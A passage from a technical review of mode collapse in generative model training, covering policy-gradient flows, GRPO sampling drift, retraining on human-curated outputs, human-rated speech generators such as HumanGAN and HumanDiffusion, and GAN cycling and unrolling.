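Collapse also takes longer when the gap between the scores is smaller. With a gap of 0.05, the warm voice takes until t = 100 to outnumber the husky one by 99 to 1. With a gap of 0.01, it would take until t = 500. With a gap of 0.001, the ratio would have changed by only about 10% by t = 100. If training runs long enough, even a difference too small for any listener to care about decides the outcome, but a run of ordinary length may end before that happens.

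Outputs with equal scores keep their original ratio. In the limit, this flow removes every output below the top score from the starting distribution and scales up the remaining probabilities. For right-or-wrong scores, Dymetman calls the result the filtered model. It is one of infinitely many optima, but it preserves all the variety the starting model had among correct answers.

### When an output's own probability multiplies its update

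Ordinary gradient ascent takes a different path. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out what happens when training follows the gradient of the average score with respect to the numbers z_i. Each z_i then changes at the rate p_i(D_i − D̄), and the log-ratio of two outputs follows

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i(D_i-\bar D)-p_j(D_j-\bar D)$$

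The size of the update also depends on the output's own probability. The model is trained on outputs it samples, and it samples common outputs more often, so a common output gets a larger total update than a rare one with the same score.

This can favour the wrong voice for a while. At the start, the warm voice scores 0.19 above the average and has a probability of 0.2, which makes 0.038. The husky voice scores only 0.14 above the average but has a probability of 0.3, which makes 0.042. The husky voice therefore gains slightly on the warm one, even though listeners like it less. Solving the equations numerically gives these results for the two flows:

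| | Natural-gradient flow (warm / husky / tinny) | Softmax gradient flow (warm / husky / tinny) |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 20% / 30% / 50% | 20% / 30% / 50% |
| t = 10 | 50% / 46% / 4% | 30% / 45% / 25% |
| t = 100 | 99% / 1% / 0% | 81% / 17% / 2% |
| Warm overtakes husky | t ≈ 8 | t ≈ 35 |
| Warm reaches 99% | t ≈ 100 | t ≈ 900 |

Times are not really comparable across methods, because each method has its own learning rate, so the order of events is more informative. Under softmax gradient flow, a voice that starts with a higher probability can stay more probable than a higher-scoring one for some time.

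The destination is the same. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove that under softmax gradient flow every output below the top score eventually disappears, provided the scores are not all equal. (Sinha and colleagues write in their abstract that log-ratios change linearly with the difference in reward. That describes natural-gradient flow and doesn't match their own theorem. They also present collapse as independent of entropy regularisation, but an entropy bonus would add a term that the theorem leaves out.)

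Barzdukas and colleagues tested a similar idea in a language model with 1 billion parameters. They first taught it two modes of responding, labelled Alice and Bob, which it used about equally often. Alice answered questions tagged "A" correctly and refused those tagged "B", while Bob did the reverse. They then rewarded only correct answers to questions tagged "A". The probability of Alice rose to nearly 1, accuracy on "A" questions rose from 40% to 63%, and accuracy on "B" questions fell from 40% to zero. The two sets contained the same questions, and the original model had scored about 65% before it learned either mode. So rewarding the model mostly selected one of its existing modes and taught it little that was new. The researchers had built the modes to be easy to separate, and modes in an ordinary model may not be so distinct.

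Training from samples usually looks more like softmax gradient flow. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) explain the practical difference in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*. Estimating the natural-gradient update from samples requires correcting for how likely each sampled action was, whereas in the softmax version this correction cancels out. The natural-gradient estimate is therefore noisier, especially when a rare output is sampled and gets a very large correction.

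Both flows assume that training can change the probability of each output separately. But a neural network shares its parameters among all its outputs, so making one more likely also changes the probability of similar ones.

A generator can learn from the slope of the score, as in the speech experiments of Fujii and colleagues. Each update then moves an output slightly towards higher-rated sounds nearby. Suppose the ratings have one peak at 0.95 and another at 0.90. If each output could move independently, those near the lower peak would climb to its top and stay there. The generator would lose the variety within each mode but keep both modes, at least until shared parameters pulled some outputs from one peak to the other. The average score would be highest with every output on the 0.95 peak, but small uphill steps need not lead there.

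### Whether equal scores also collapse

In Sinha and colleagues' equation, outputs with equal scores keep their probabilities, because each score equals the average and D_i − D̄ is zero. This contradicts their argument that collapse does not depend on unequal rewards. They claim that a slightly more common output gets a larger update even when every output has the same score, and so comes to dominate. Rad and colleagues find that when a rater can't distinguish good from bad, GRPO also leaves the probabilities unchanged if there is no sampling noise.

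The claim has more force when there are also worse outputs to eliminate. Suppose a maths problem has two correct methods, algebra and geometry, which each score 1, while wrong answers score 0. The average score is then one minus the probability of a wrong answer, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_{\text{algebra}}}{p_{\text{geometry}}}=(p_{\text{algebra}}-p_{\text{geometry}})\;p_{\text{wrong}}$$

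If algebra is ahead, it gains on geometry for as long as the model makes mistakes. Barzdukas and colleagues prove this in general: among outputs that share the top score, the one that starts ahead keeps increasing its lead. But the gain is proportional to the share of wrong answers, which is shrinking. Starting from 30% algebra, 20% geometry and 50% wrong answers, the flow goes as follows:

| Time (approx.) | Wrong | Algebra | Geometry | Algebra ÷ geometry |
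|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| 9 | 10% | 62% | 28% | 2.2 |
| 66 | 1% | 82% | 17% | 4.8 |
| 560 | 0.1% | 93% | 7% | 13 |

Algebra's share approaches 100%, but geometry's share eventually falls only in proportion to one over the square root of training time, so each further halving requires training for four times as long. Rad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for GRPO, where the correct answer with the largest initial share eventually dominates. Under natural-gradient flow, the ratio would stay at 1.5 however long training lasted.

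Sinha and colleagues correctly identify where softmax gradient flow ends in this example, but they wrongly treat equal scores as sufficient for collapse. The effect is weak for a model that is already nearly always correct, and strongest early in training, when there are many errors to remove and one method is well ahead of another.

They also tested two equally rewarded endpoints on a grid, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both early but eventually reached the endpoint with 35 paths almost every time. This fits the idea that a head start matters. But the experiment used finite batches of samples, so it can't separate the effect of the exact flow from chance.

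### Drift caused by sampling

Chance can produce collapse even when the average update is zero. Suppose two answers both score 1, a model gives each half the time, and there are no wrong answers. REINFORCE, the simplest reinforcement-learning update, raises the probability of whatever the model just sampled in proportion to its score. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one sample per update, drawing the first answer changes the probabilities to 52.5% and 47.5%, and drawing the second does the reverse. These changes cancel on average, but only one happens, and the next draw starts from the new probabilities. Over many updates, the probabilities drift randomly until the model almost never gives one of the answers.

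In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) consider a simple choice among several equally good options and one bad one. They prove that, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, both REINFORCE and GRPO end up choosing a single good option. When one good option happens to be reinforced, it becomes more likely to be sampled and reinforced again.

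Lochab and colleagues observed this process in a small artificial task with three correct outputs. When one output started out more probable than the others, GRPO widened the gap until that output dominated. When all three started out equally probable, training still collapsed onto one of them by chance. The exact softmax flow can't produce this second result, because equally good outputs that start with equal probabilities keep them equal under that flow.

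Rare outputs are especially likely to be lost. If a correct answer has a 1% probability and training draws eight answers per prompt, the answer has about an 8% chance of appearing. When it doesn't appear, updates that favour the other correct answers reduce its probability further. Lochab and colleagues describe the loss as irreversible once the probability is far below one divided by the number of answers drawn. A lucky draw could still bring the answer back, although the chance gets smaller as training continues.

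GRPO subtracts the batch's average score from each answer's score, so if every answer is correct, each has an advantage of zero and the update does nothing. The model can therefore drift among correct answers only when the batch contains at least one wrong answer. Plain REINFORCE doesn't subtract the average, so the drift continues even when every answer is right.

Repeating the run with different random seeds can help tell the two causes apart. If the same mode wins every time, the scores or the starting probabilities probably favoured it, but if the winner varies, chance is the more likely cause. Larger batches reduce the drift but do not change the exact flow, so they would not stop the husky voice from disappearing.

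### Retraining on outputs that people select

A generator can follow the same path without anyone computing a gradient of the score. Image services often show a user several pictures for one prompt, and the user keeps a favourite. The favourites end up on the web or in datasets, and developers train later models on them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses this loop. In each round, the current model produces K candidates, and a person picks candidate x with probability proportional to e^{r(x)}, where r is the person's underlying score. The next model learns to match the distribution of the picks.

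As K grows, the rule for one round approaches

$$p_{t+1}(x)=\frac{p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}}{\sum_{x'} p_t(x')\,e^{r(x')}}$$

This follows the natural-gradient path in whole steps. If r is the listeners' rating of the three voices, ten rounds with very many candidates give exactly the t = 10 row of the first table. Ferbach and colleagues note that t rounds are equivalent to RLHF with a KL penalty of strength 1/t, which is relevant to early stopping. Selection is weaker with fewer candidates. One round raises the warm voice from 20% to 23.9% with unlimited candidates, but only to 21.9% if people choose between two.

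Each retraining step here is ordinary distribution matching, so the loss of variety comes from the selection. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, if every round trains only on selected outputs, the average of e^r, where r is an output's score, rises to its maximum and its variance falls to zero. If the starting model gives the top-scoring outputs some probability, the process converges to the starting distribution restricted to those outputs. Outputs tied for the top score therefore keep their original relative proportions, and all others disappear, even those that score only slightly lower.

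They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images, simulated choices selected 2,500 of them, and the model trained on the selection. When the score was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the model collapsed to aeroplanes, as expected. A score can also reduce variety through a bias that nobody intended. In another test, the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This score wasn't designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares became more and more unequal.

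Making real photographs two thirds of the training data kept the classes roughly balanced, and the average score still rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far such a mixture can move from the reference data, but only when selected images are a small enough share of it. If people choose among four candidates, that share must be below a quarter. The experiment used a third, which the proof covers only for choices between two candidates, so the proof does not cover the stability they observed.

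Later work has looked at less favourable conditions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) again found a drift towards aeroplanes when that was the preferred class. It also found that adding a limited amount of real data was not enough to counter people who choose images maliciously. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), the score is not fixed, because people's tastes change along with the images they see. The paper lists drifting preferences and a collapse of diversity as risks, and treats the choice of reference data as a way to steer the result.

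Variety can also shrink without selection. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) models a collection of texts that a simple language model repeatedly learns from and partly replaces with its own output. The rules don't penalise rare words, but each batch is finite, so chance can leave a rare word out. A word with a frequency of one in a thousand has about a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 1,000 words. If the next model trains on that batch alone, with no allowance for unseen words, it will never produce the word again.

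## Human listeners as the score: HumanGAN and HumanDiffusion

Fujii and colleagues trained HumanGAN to maximise listeners' ratings, whereas Ueda and colleagues designed HumanDiffusion to sample sounds in proportion to how acceptable listeners find them. Both experiments are small enough to follow from the recordings to the final ratings.

### The vowel and its map of ratings

Fujii and colleagues used recordings of 199 female speakers saying the Japanese vowel /a/. They used software to represent each 5-millisecond slice as 513 numbers, which give the strength of the sound at different frequencies. They then reduced these to two numbers per voice with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most. They rescaled both numbers to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the recorded voices.

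Every point on the resulting plane corresponds to a sound. To synthesise each sound, the team took pitch and all other features from the speaker nearest the centre, then repeated the slice 200 times to make one second of audio. They divided the plane into a grid and had at least five of 96 listeners rate the sound for each cell. The highly rated region extended well beyond the recorded voices. The team used this map to choose the generator's starting point, so it affected the results even though the training updates did not use it.

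### From listeners' answers to a gradient

HumanGAN's generator takes two random numbers between −1 and 1 and outputs a point on the plane. It has two hidden layers of four units each and only 42 adjustable parameters. In each training step it produced 100 points from the same 100 pairs of random numbers. The random nudges Δx came from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. For each nudge, a listener compared the sounds at x + Δx and x − Δx, where x is the generated point, and rated them from 1 (the first is much more natural) to 5 (the second is much more natural). The team converted these ratings to values of ΔD from 1 to −1, with 0 for equally natural sounds.

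Natural evolution strategies, a method that estimates gradients from trial changes alone, then combines the answers for R nudges:

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial x}\approx\frac{1}{2\sigma R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Delta D^{(r)}\,\Delta x^{(r)}$$

Suppose σ is 1 and a listener hears two pairs made from the same point. The listener slightly prefers the plus version for the nudge (0.6, −0.2), so ΔD is 0.5, and slightly prefers the minus version for the nudge (−0.4, 0.8), so ΔD is −0.5. Multiplying each nudge by its ΔD gives (0.3, −0.1) and (0.2, −0.4), and the estimated gradient is (0.125, −0.125). Backpropagation then moves the generator's output in that direction.

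The formula works because, for a small nudge, ΔD is roughly twice the slope of D along Δx. Multiplying by Δx and averaging over many random nudges gives 2σ² times the gradient, so the correct divisor is 2σ²R, as *HumanACGAN* prints. Fujii and colleagues print σ instead of σ², which makes no difference because they set σ = 1.

However, a nudge of that size is as large as the standard deviation of the recorded voices. The averaged answers therefore give the slope of a blurred map, in which each sound's rating is mixed with those of its neighbours. Two equally high, narrow peaks less than about 2 units apart would merge into one hill, and training would move sounds into the space between them. Smaller nudges would blur the map less, but Fujii and colleagues warn that listeners can't hear the difference between sounds that are too close together. They tried several values of σ before settling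 on one.

The method also needs more human judgements when sounds have more dimensions. The five nudges for each sound explore only five directions, which is plenty in two dimensions, but in the original 513 they would capture on average only about 1% of the gradient's squared length. This is why the team worked with two principal components, and why success there is weak evidence that the method would work for full speech.

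### What the rising ratings show

Fujii and colleagues report two ways training can fail. If the generator's first outputs lie near the peak of the ratings, the result is mode collapse, which they attribute to the objective itself. If the first outputs lie far outside the acceptable region, listeners compare two equally unnatural sounds and answer "equal", so the gradient vanishes. To avoid both, the team redrew the generator's random starting parameters until its outputs covered the highly rated parts of the map. Much of the spread in the generator's outputs was therefore there before training began.

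Over the four training steps, the outputs moved towards higher-rated parts of the map and their ratings rose. Ratings also rose for sounds made from fresh noise. Fujii and colleagues concluded that the generator could represent the human-acceptable distribution, but a rising average does not establish this.

A simple example shows why. Let the rating be 1 at the centre of the plane and fall off as a bell curve, D(x) = exp(−|x|²/18). The human-acceptable distribution is then a Gaussian with variance 9 in each direction. If a generator produces a Gaussian with the same centre and variance v, its average rating works out as 9/(9 + v):

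| Generator's variance in each direction | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 25 (too broad) | 0.26 |
| 9 (matches the human-acceptable distribution) | 0.50 |
| 1 (too narrow) | 0.90 |
| 0.01 (almost one sound) | 0.999 |

If a generator starts too broad, its average score rises as it narrows towards the target, and keeps rising as it narrows past the target towards a single sound. In this example, any average above 0.50 means that the generator produces the best sounds too often. The test with fresh noise shows that the improvement extended beyond the 100 training inputs. But a small, smooth network maps new noise to points close to the old ones, so the test is weak evidence of coverage.

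A direct test would compare the share of outputs in each grid cell with the share expected from the cell's rating. Fujii and colleagues plotted the outputs on the map needed for this test, but don't report the comparison. Their run also ended after four steps, so we can't tell from it how longer training would have affected the spread.

### Adding classes of sound

A speech system usually has to produce a particular sound on request. *HumanACGAN* therefore gives the generator a class label, here the vowel /i/ or /e/, and has listeners answer a second question about each pair: which sound is more acceptable as the requested vowel? The objective adds the two kinds of rating,

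$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[D_S(G(z_n,c_n))+\lambda\,D_C(G(z_n,c_n),c_n)\big]$$

where c is the label, D_S rates naturalness, D_C rates fit to the class, and λ sets the weight of the second rating. The experiment used λ = 2 and a run of the same length as HumanGAN's, with 50 points, five nudges and four steps. This makes 1,000 pairs, each with two questions. In a final test with 160 listeners, both kinds of rating had risen, including for fresh noise.

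Class labels prevent the generator from dropping a whole vowel, since half of the noise inputs carry each label, but they don't encourage variety within a vowel. A generator that produced only one ideal /i/ and one ideal /e/ would maximise the objective, and *HumanACGAN* acknowledges that HumanGAN's problems with mode collapse and vanishing gradients remain. Before training, the team redrew the initial parameters until the outputs covered the highly rated regions and the points for each vowel overlapped the other vowel's region, so that training still had to separate the vowels.

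### Sampling in proportion to ratings

Ueda and colleagues changed the aim from climbing the ratings to sampling from the human-acceptable distribution, p_human = D/Z. Their method needs its log-density gradient, the direction in which log p_human rises fastest. Since log p_human is log D − log Z and Z is the same for every sound, Z drops out:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_{human}(x)}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial \log D(x)}{\partial x}=\frac{1}{D(x)}\,\frac{\partial D(x)}{\partial x}$$

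So nobody has to add up the ratings of all possible sounds. But the formula requires both the rating, D, and its slope, and HumanGAN's comparisons provide only the slope. Ueda and colleagues therefore had listeners rate each sound in a pair separately. The difference between the two ratings helps to estimate the slope, and their average helps to estimate D.

They used the same vowel and the same kind of plane. They scattered three points around each of 100 real sounds and made 20 pairs from each point. They collected 12,000 ratings from 150 listeners. A neural network then learned to predict the rating and its slope anywhere on the plane, so the later steps needed no more human ratings.

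To produce sounds, Ueda and colleagues used Langevin dynamics, a procedure that combines small uphill moves with random ones. It starts from a real sound and repeats

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,S(x_t)+\epsilon\, r$$

where S is the network's estimate of the log-density gradient, ε is the step size and r is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient moves samples towards higher ratings while the noise scatters them. With very small steps and a very long run, the two balance so that each region receives samples in proportion to its total rating.

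The bell-shaped example makes this concrete. In one direction, its log-density gradient is −x/9. With ε = 0.5 and starting points of variance 1, the spread changes as follows:

| Steps | Variance with noise | Variance without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.97 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 8.57 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 9.06 | 0.00 |

Without the noise, every sample ends up at the centre. Adding it makes the variance settle close to the target value of 9, with a small excess that disappears as ε gets smaller. The amount of noise matters, since halving its variance would roughly halve the final variance of the samples. Even the right amount of noise can't guarantee that samples reach every mode in a reasonable time. If listeners accepted two separate groups of sounds and rejected everything between them, samples that started in one group might take a very long time to reach the other.

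### The pull towards real voices

Ratings gave almost no gradient for sounds more than about 5 units from the centre, because listeners found them equally bad. In preliminary experiments, this kept the sampling from converging. A likely reason is that listeners seldom set the slider to exactly zero. If they give even the worst sounds a rating of 0.05, the total Z over an unlimited plane is infinite, and the samples have no distribution to converge to.

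Ueda and colleagues therefore added a term to each estimated slope:

$$\frac{\partial D(x)}{\partial x}\leftarrow\frac{\partial D(x)}{\partial x}+b\,(x-x_{real})$$

Here x_real is the recorded sound that the point x came from. With a negative b, this term pulls samples back towards real voices and changes the distribution they settle into. If listeners rated every point on the plane 0.7, the ratings would not limit the spread, but the samples would still settle at a variance of about 10 around the real voices with b = −0.07, and about 1 with b = −0.7. The final spread therefore depends partly on b, which the researchers choose but don't include in their published settings.

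Much of what the network learned probably came from the pull. Ueda and colleagues give the standard deviation of the scattered points as 10. If that figure is right, about 85% of those points had at least one coordinate beyond ±5, where the listeners' answers contributed almost nothing.

The samples ended with variances of 9.2 and 8.9 in the two directions, compared with 1.0 for the real voices. This is the paper's main evidence that HumanDiffusion covers a wider distribution than the recordings do. But the printed settings can't have produced these variances. With a step size of 0.0001 and 100,000 steps, the noise adds a variance of only 0.001, so samples that start with a variance of 1 would hardly spread. The step size may be a misprint. If 0.0001 is ε² instead of the step size ε, the noise adds up to 10 over the whole run, which would be enough. But it would add only 1 in the first 10,000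 steps, and according to the paper, the distribution had converged by then.

In a listening test, 40 people each rated 20 sounds, so each sound received two ratings on average. The 200 generated sounds averaged 69 out of 100, and 200 sounds from the real-data distribution averaged 73. The generated sounds were much more spread out than the real voices and nearly as acceptable, which a collapsed generator could not achieve. It is less clear whether the generator produced them in the right proportions. If ratings fell off as in the bell-shaped example, samples that matched the human-acceptable distribution would score 44% lower than real voices, but the observed gap is about 5%. The gap could be this small because ratings are roughly equal across a broad range of sounds, or because the sampler produces highly rated sounds too often. Comparing the samples with a map of new ratings could distinguish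 these explanations, but Ueda and colleagues compared the samples' spread only with that of real voices.

### How fair the comparison with HumanGAN is

Ueda and colleagues also trained a HumanGAN for comparison, and its outputs collapsed into a small region. The collapse is consistent with the argument against maximising a fixed score, but the experiment is a weaker test of HumanGAN than it appears.

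They ran the generator for 10,000 steps, instead of the four that Fujii and colleagues had used. At the original experiment's 500 answers per step, this would have taken five million answers from listeners, so they replaced the listeners with the gradients that HumanDiffusion's network had learned. Those gradients already included the pull towards real voices, and after training they pointed to the centre of the plane. A generator that follows such gradients for long enough will collapse to the centre even if listeners like a wide range of sounds equally well. The result therefore can't separate the effect of maximising human ratings from that of the added pull.

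The pull affected HumanDiffusion too, but the noise counteracted it. The comparison shows that, on the same learned gradients, a sampler with noise stays spread out while a generator that only moves uphill does not. This supports noise as the explanation, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly HumanGAN would collapse with real listeners.

HumanDiffusion also needed more adjustment than the paper's description of it as free of heuristics suggests. In addition to the pull, it used real voices as starting points, which HumanGAN's objective doesn't require. It estimated D at each point as the most common of the 20 values, found by smoothing their distribution. The sampling did not converge when the average was used instead. These choices seem reasonable, and they make HumanDiffusion easier to run than HumanGAN. Starting from recordings, for example, is simpler than redrawing a generator until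 it fits a map.

### Sampling directly from people's choices

People's choices can also drive a sampler without any gradient or network. In Markov chain Monte Carlo with People, which Sanborn and Griffiths introduced in 2008, a participant repeatedly chooses between the current sound and a random alternative, and the chosen sound becomes the current one. If two sounds have acceptability scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and people choose between them in proportion to those scores, they pick the better sound 60% of the time. The chain spends 60% of its time on that sound and 40% on the other, matching the human-acceptable distribution. If people always picked the better sound, the chain would reach it and stay there.

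The sampler therefore depends on people being inconsistent. In *Gibbs Sampling with People*, Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020) explain this inconsistency as noise in how much a person likes each option at the moment of choice. On their account, the chain samples from a distribution proportional to e^{γℓ(x)}, where ℓ(x) is how much people like x on average and γ grows as the noise shrinks. When ℓ is log D and γ is 1, this is the human-acceptable distribution. Raising γ to 5 changes the shares of the two sounds from 60% and 40% to 88% and 12%. Averaging several people's answers at each step is the usual remedy for unreliable ratings, but it also removes variety, because reducing the noise moves the procedure from sampling towards maximising.

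Their own method replaces the choice between two options with a slider that changes one feature at a time. In one experiment, 134 participants adjusted two intervals to make three-note chords more pleasant. The combined samples from the 50 chains had many separate peaks, including the major triad and other standard chords of Western music, so sampling with human responses can preserve many modes. The highest peaks were rated better than the raw samples. In a test with colours, averaging ten answers at each step also produced higher-rated results. Both findings fit the expected trade-off, in which higher average ratings come with less spread.

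van Rijn, Mertes and colleagues (2024), in *Giving Robots a Voice*, used the slider method with a speech synthesiser. In their study, 803 people adjusted eight controls to find voices for 175 pictures of robots, and the team combined five answers at each step. Ratings improved over the steps and then levelled off. The aim was one fitting voice per robot, so the narrowing that comes with combined answers was an advantage. The same holds for Tian, Liu and Lee (2024), in *Personalized Voice Synthesis through Human-in-the-Loop Coordinate Descent*, whose method helps people who have lost their voice to search for a single target voice by ear.

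Recent samplers also use a network to speed up the search, which raises a problem similar to HumanDiffusion's pull towards real voices. In *PriorProbe*, a study of how individuals read facial expressions, Yan, Chater and Sanborn (2026) let an expression-recognition network propose the options from which a person chooses. The chain then samples from the product of the person's distribution and the network's. To recover the person's expectations about how common each emotion is, they reweight the samples to divide out the network's contribution. HumanDiffusion makes no comparable correction.

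In a simpler arrangement, a person accepts or rejects what a generator proposes. *Human-Machine Collaboration on Generative Meta-Learning* (2026) analyses a model in which people accept samples in proportion to how useful they find them, and the accepted samples become training data. The analysis assumes that the generator already covers everything in the target distribution. The method can't work without this assumption, because accepting or rejecting samples can't restore outputs that the generator never proposes.

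### People in the loop for image models

Most work of this kind on image generators has tried to get higher ratings with fewer answers from people. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (2023) offers a provable way to improve an image using only people's rankings. *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (2023) introduces D3PO, which updates the generator from preferences without first learning a score.

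*HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of answers further. In each round, a person sorts a batch of images from Stable Diffusion into good and bad and picks the best one. A small network learns to place good images near the best and bad ones further away, and reinforcement learning then rewards each image for its similarity to the best. On the task of drawing a normal human hand, the success rate rose from 11.9% to 34.2% after 1,152 judgements, while D3PO had reached 33.3% after about 5,000.

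This reward is narrower than a listener's rating because it scores images that resemble that round's favourite above others that are equally good. Rewarding similarity to the average of all the good images would reduce variety less, but on one task it lowered the success rate from 91% to 82%. HERO also starts many of the next round's images from noise close to the favourite's. Hiranaka and colleagues found that a larger share of such images can speed up training but may reduce diversity, and they settled on half.

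They measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between pairs of images for the same prompt. Diversity was slightly lower after training than in the original Stable Diffusion. One might expect a larger loss from a score built around a single favourite. The loss may have been small because the runs lasted only eight or nine rounds, and because the person could choose a different favourite in each round, which kept changing the score. Average pairwise similarity can also miss a partial collapse.

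## Mode collapse in GANs, where the score changes during training

Each generator update in a GAN partly collapses the generator towards the output that currently scores highest. Unlike a panel of listeners, the discriminator then lowers that output's score. These corrections can lead the generator to the right mixture of outputs, but they can also keep it moving from one mode to another indefinitely.

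### Cycling between modes

In the earlier two-vowel example, each vowel makes up half of the real data. If the generator makes "ah" 90% of the time, a fully trained discriminator scores "ah" at 0.36 and "oh" at 0.83. A generator that responded as strongly as possible would switch to making only "oh". The retrained discriminator would then score "ah" at 1 and "oh" at 0.33, and the generator would switch back to "ah".

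Smaller steps don't necessarily stop the cycle. Let u be the share of "ah" minus its correct value of one half, and let v be the score of "ah" minus the score of "oh". In the simplest GAN objective, the discriminator raises the average score of real sounds minus that of generated ones, and the generator lowers it. Here the difference is −uv, so very small gradient steps by both networks give

$$\frac{du}{dt}=v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=-u$$

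If u = 0.4 and v = 0 at the start, the solution is u = 0.4 cos t, so the share of "ah" swings between 90% and 10% forever. It doesn't stop at 50% because by then one vowel has built up a higher score than the other.

Metz and colleagues saw this form of cycling when they trained a standard GAN on data in eight narrow clusters around a ring, a common test for mode collapse. The GAN kept moving round the ring without settling. When they trained a different kind of generator on handwritten digits, it cycled through digit-like blobs in the same way.

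### Unrolling the discriminator

Metz and colleagues' remedy, the unrolled GAN, lets the generator take the discriminator's next few updates into account. Before each generator update, the program works out what the discriminator's parameters θ_D would become after K more updates. It then evaluates the GAN objective f with those future parameters, θ_D^K. They depend on the generator's parameters θ_G, so the gradient has two terms:

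$$\frac{df_K}{d\theta_G}=\frac{\partial f(\theta_G,\theta_D^K)}{\partial \theta_G}+\frac{\partial f(\theta_G,\theta_D^K)}{\partial \theta_D^K}\,\frac{d\theta_D^K}{d\theta_G}$$

The first term treats the discriminator as fixed. The second accounts for how the discriminator would respond to a change in the generator, so it discourages changes that the discriminator would learn to penalise over its next few updates. The actual discriminator then takes only one ordinary step. Training the discriminator for K real steps before each generator update, as Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2014, uses only the first term.

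In the two-vowel game, K discriminator updates of size η change v to v − Kηu. Putting this into the generator's objective changes the generator's rule to du/dt = v − 2Kηu. The extra term damps the swings, so the share of "ah" settles at 50%. On the ring, samples from a GAN with 10 unrolling steps quickly spread over all eight clusters and stayed there.

Metz and colleagues also tested unrolling on the three-digit images, whose 1,000 combinations are equally common. They counted the combinations in 25,600 images from each trained generator. They also reported the reverse KL divergence from the even distribution. That makes it possible to work out the effective number of modes, which is 1,000 × exp(−KL):

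| Discriminator size relative to the generator | Unrolling steps | Combinations found | Effective number (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0 | 30.6 | 2.5 |
| One quarter | 10 | 327.2 | 9.5 |
| One half | 0 | 628.0 | 76 |
| One half | 10 | 817.4 | 239 |

Unrolling helped in both cases, but the counts greatly overstate how varied the generators were. Most of the output from the generator that produced 327 combinations fell into a few of them. The gain with the half-size discriminator is also uncertain, because the 628 has a standard error of 141. A single unrolling step with that discriminator gave only 524 combinations, though the difference from 628 is smaller than that standard error.

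Metz and colleagues deliberately made these networks small. They found that reasonably sized ones covered all 1,000 combinations without unrolling, contrary to an earlier paper. The experiment therefore shows that unrolling can help a weak GAN, but is weaker evidence of its value for a strong one.

They tested a more ordinary GAN on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Samples looked about equally good and equally varied with and without unrolling. For each of many training images, they then searched for the noise input that gave the closest match. The GAN with 10 unrolling steps came closest for 61% of the images, and the GAN without unrolling for under 1%. The computation needed for each training step rises in proportion to the number of unrolling steps.

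### The divergence and Wasserstein losses

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which a GAN minimises, penalises missing modes. In the two-vowel case, it is 0.22 for a generator that makes only "ah" and zero for one that makes both vowels equally often. One explanation nevertheless attributes mode collapse to this divergence. *Deep Probabilistic Graphical Modeling* (2021) splits it into its two KL terms, one of which favours broad coverage and the other a narrow fit.

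Experiments also count against this explanation. Changing the generator's loss can make a GAN minimise forward KL, which strongly penalises missing modes. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, reports that such GANs still produce only a few modes. It adds that GANs often cover fewer modes than the generator has room for, whereas reverse KL favours covering as many as the generator can. It concludes that the training procedure causes the collapse. Metz and colleagues likewise note that GANs meant to minimise a mode-covering divergence usually miss part of the data.

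Changing the divergence can still make training easier. A Wasserstein GAN lets the discriminator return any number, not just values between 0 and 1, but limits how steeply that number can change from one output to a nearby one. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, define the resulting distance between the real distribution and the generator's as

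$$d_W(p_{data},p_G)=\sup_{D}\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{data}}[D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}[D(x)]\,\right|$$

where D ranges over all functions whose slope is at most 1. If every real sound is at point 0 and every generated one at point 3, the Wasserstein distance is 3. Moving the generated sounds to 0.1 reduces it to 0.1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 in both cases, so it would not register the improvement. Missing modes also add to the Wasserstein distance. If the two vowels are 4 units apart and the generator makes only "ah", half the probability has to move 4 units, and the distance is 2.

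A neural network can't represent every function with a slope of at most 1, so in practice a Wasserstein GAN minimises a weaker quantity than the Wasserstein distance. Arora and colleagues show that this quantity can be close to zero even when the generated and real distributions are far apart.

### Generators that get stuck

Goodfellow and colleagues' proof treats training as if it could adjust the probability of each output directly. In practice, training moves outputs about. Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020), in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, show that this can leave a generator stuck. In their smallest example there are two real examples and two generated outputs, and the generator tries to lower the loss against the best possible discriminator:

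| Position of the two generated outputs | Original GAN loss | Paired loss |
|---|---|---|
| One on each real example | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Both on the same real example | −0.477 | −0.347 |
| One on a real example, the other elsewhere | −0.347 | −0.347 |
| Neither on a real example | 0 | 0 |

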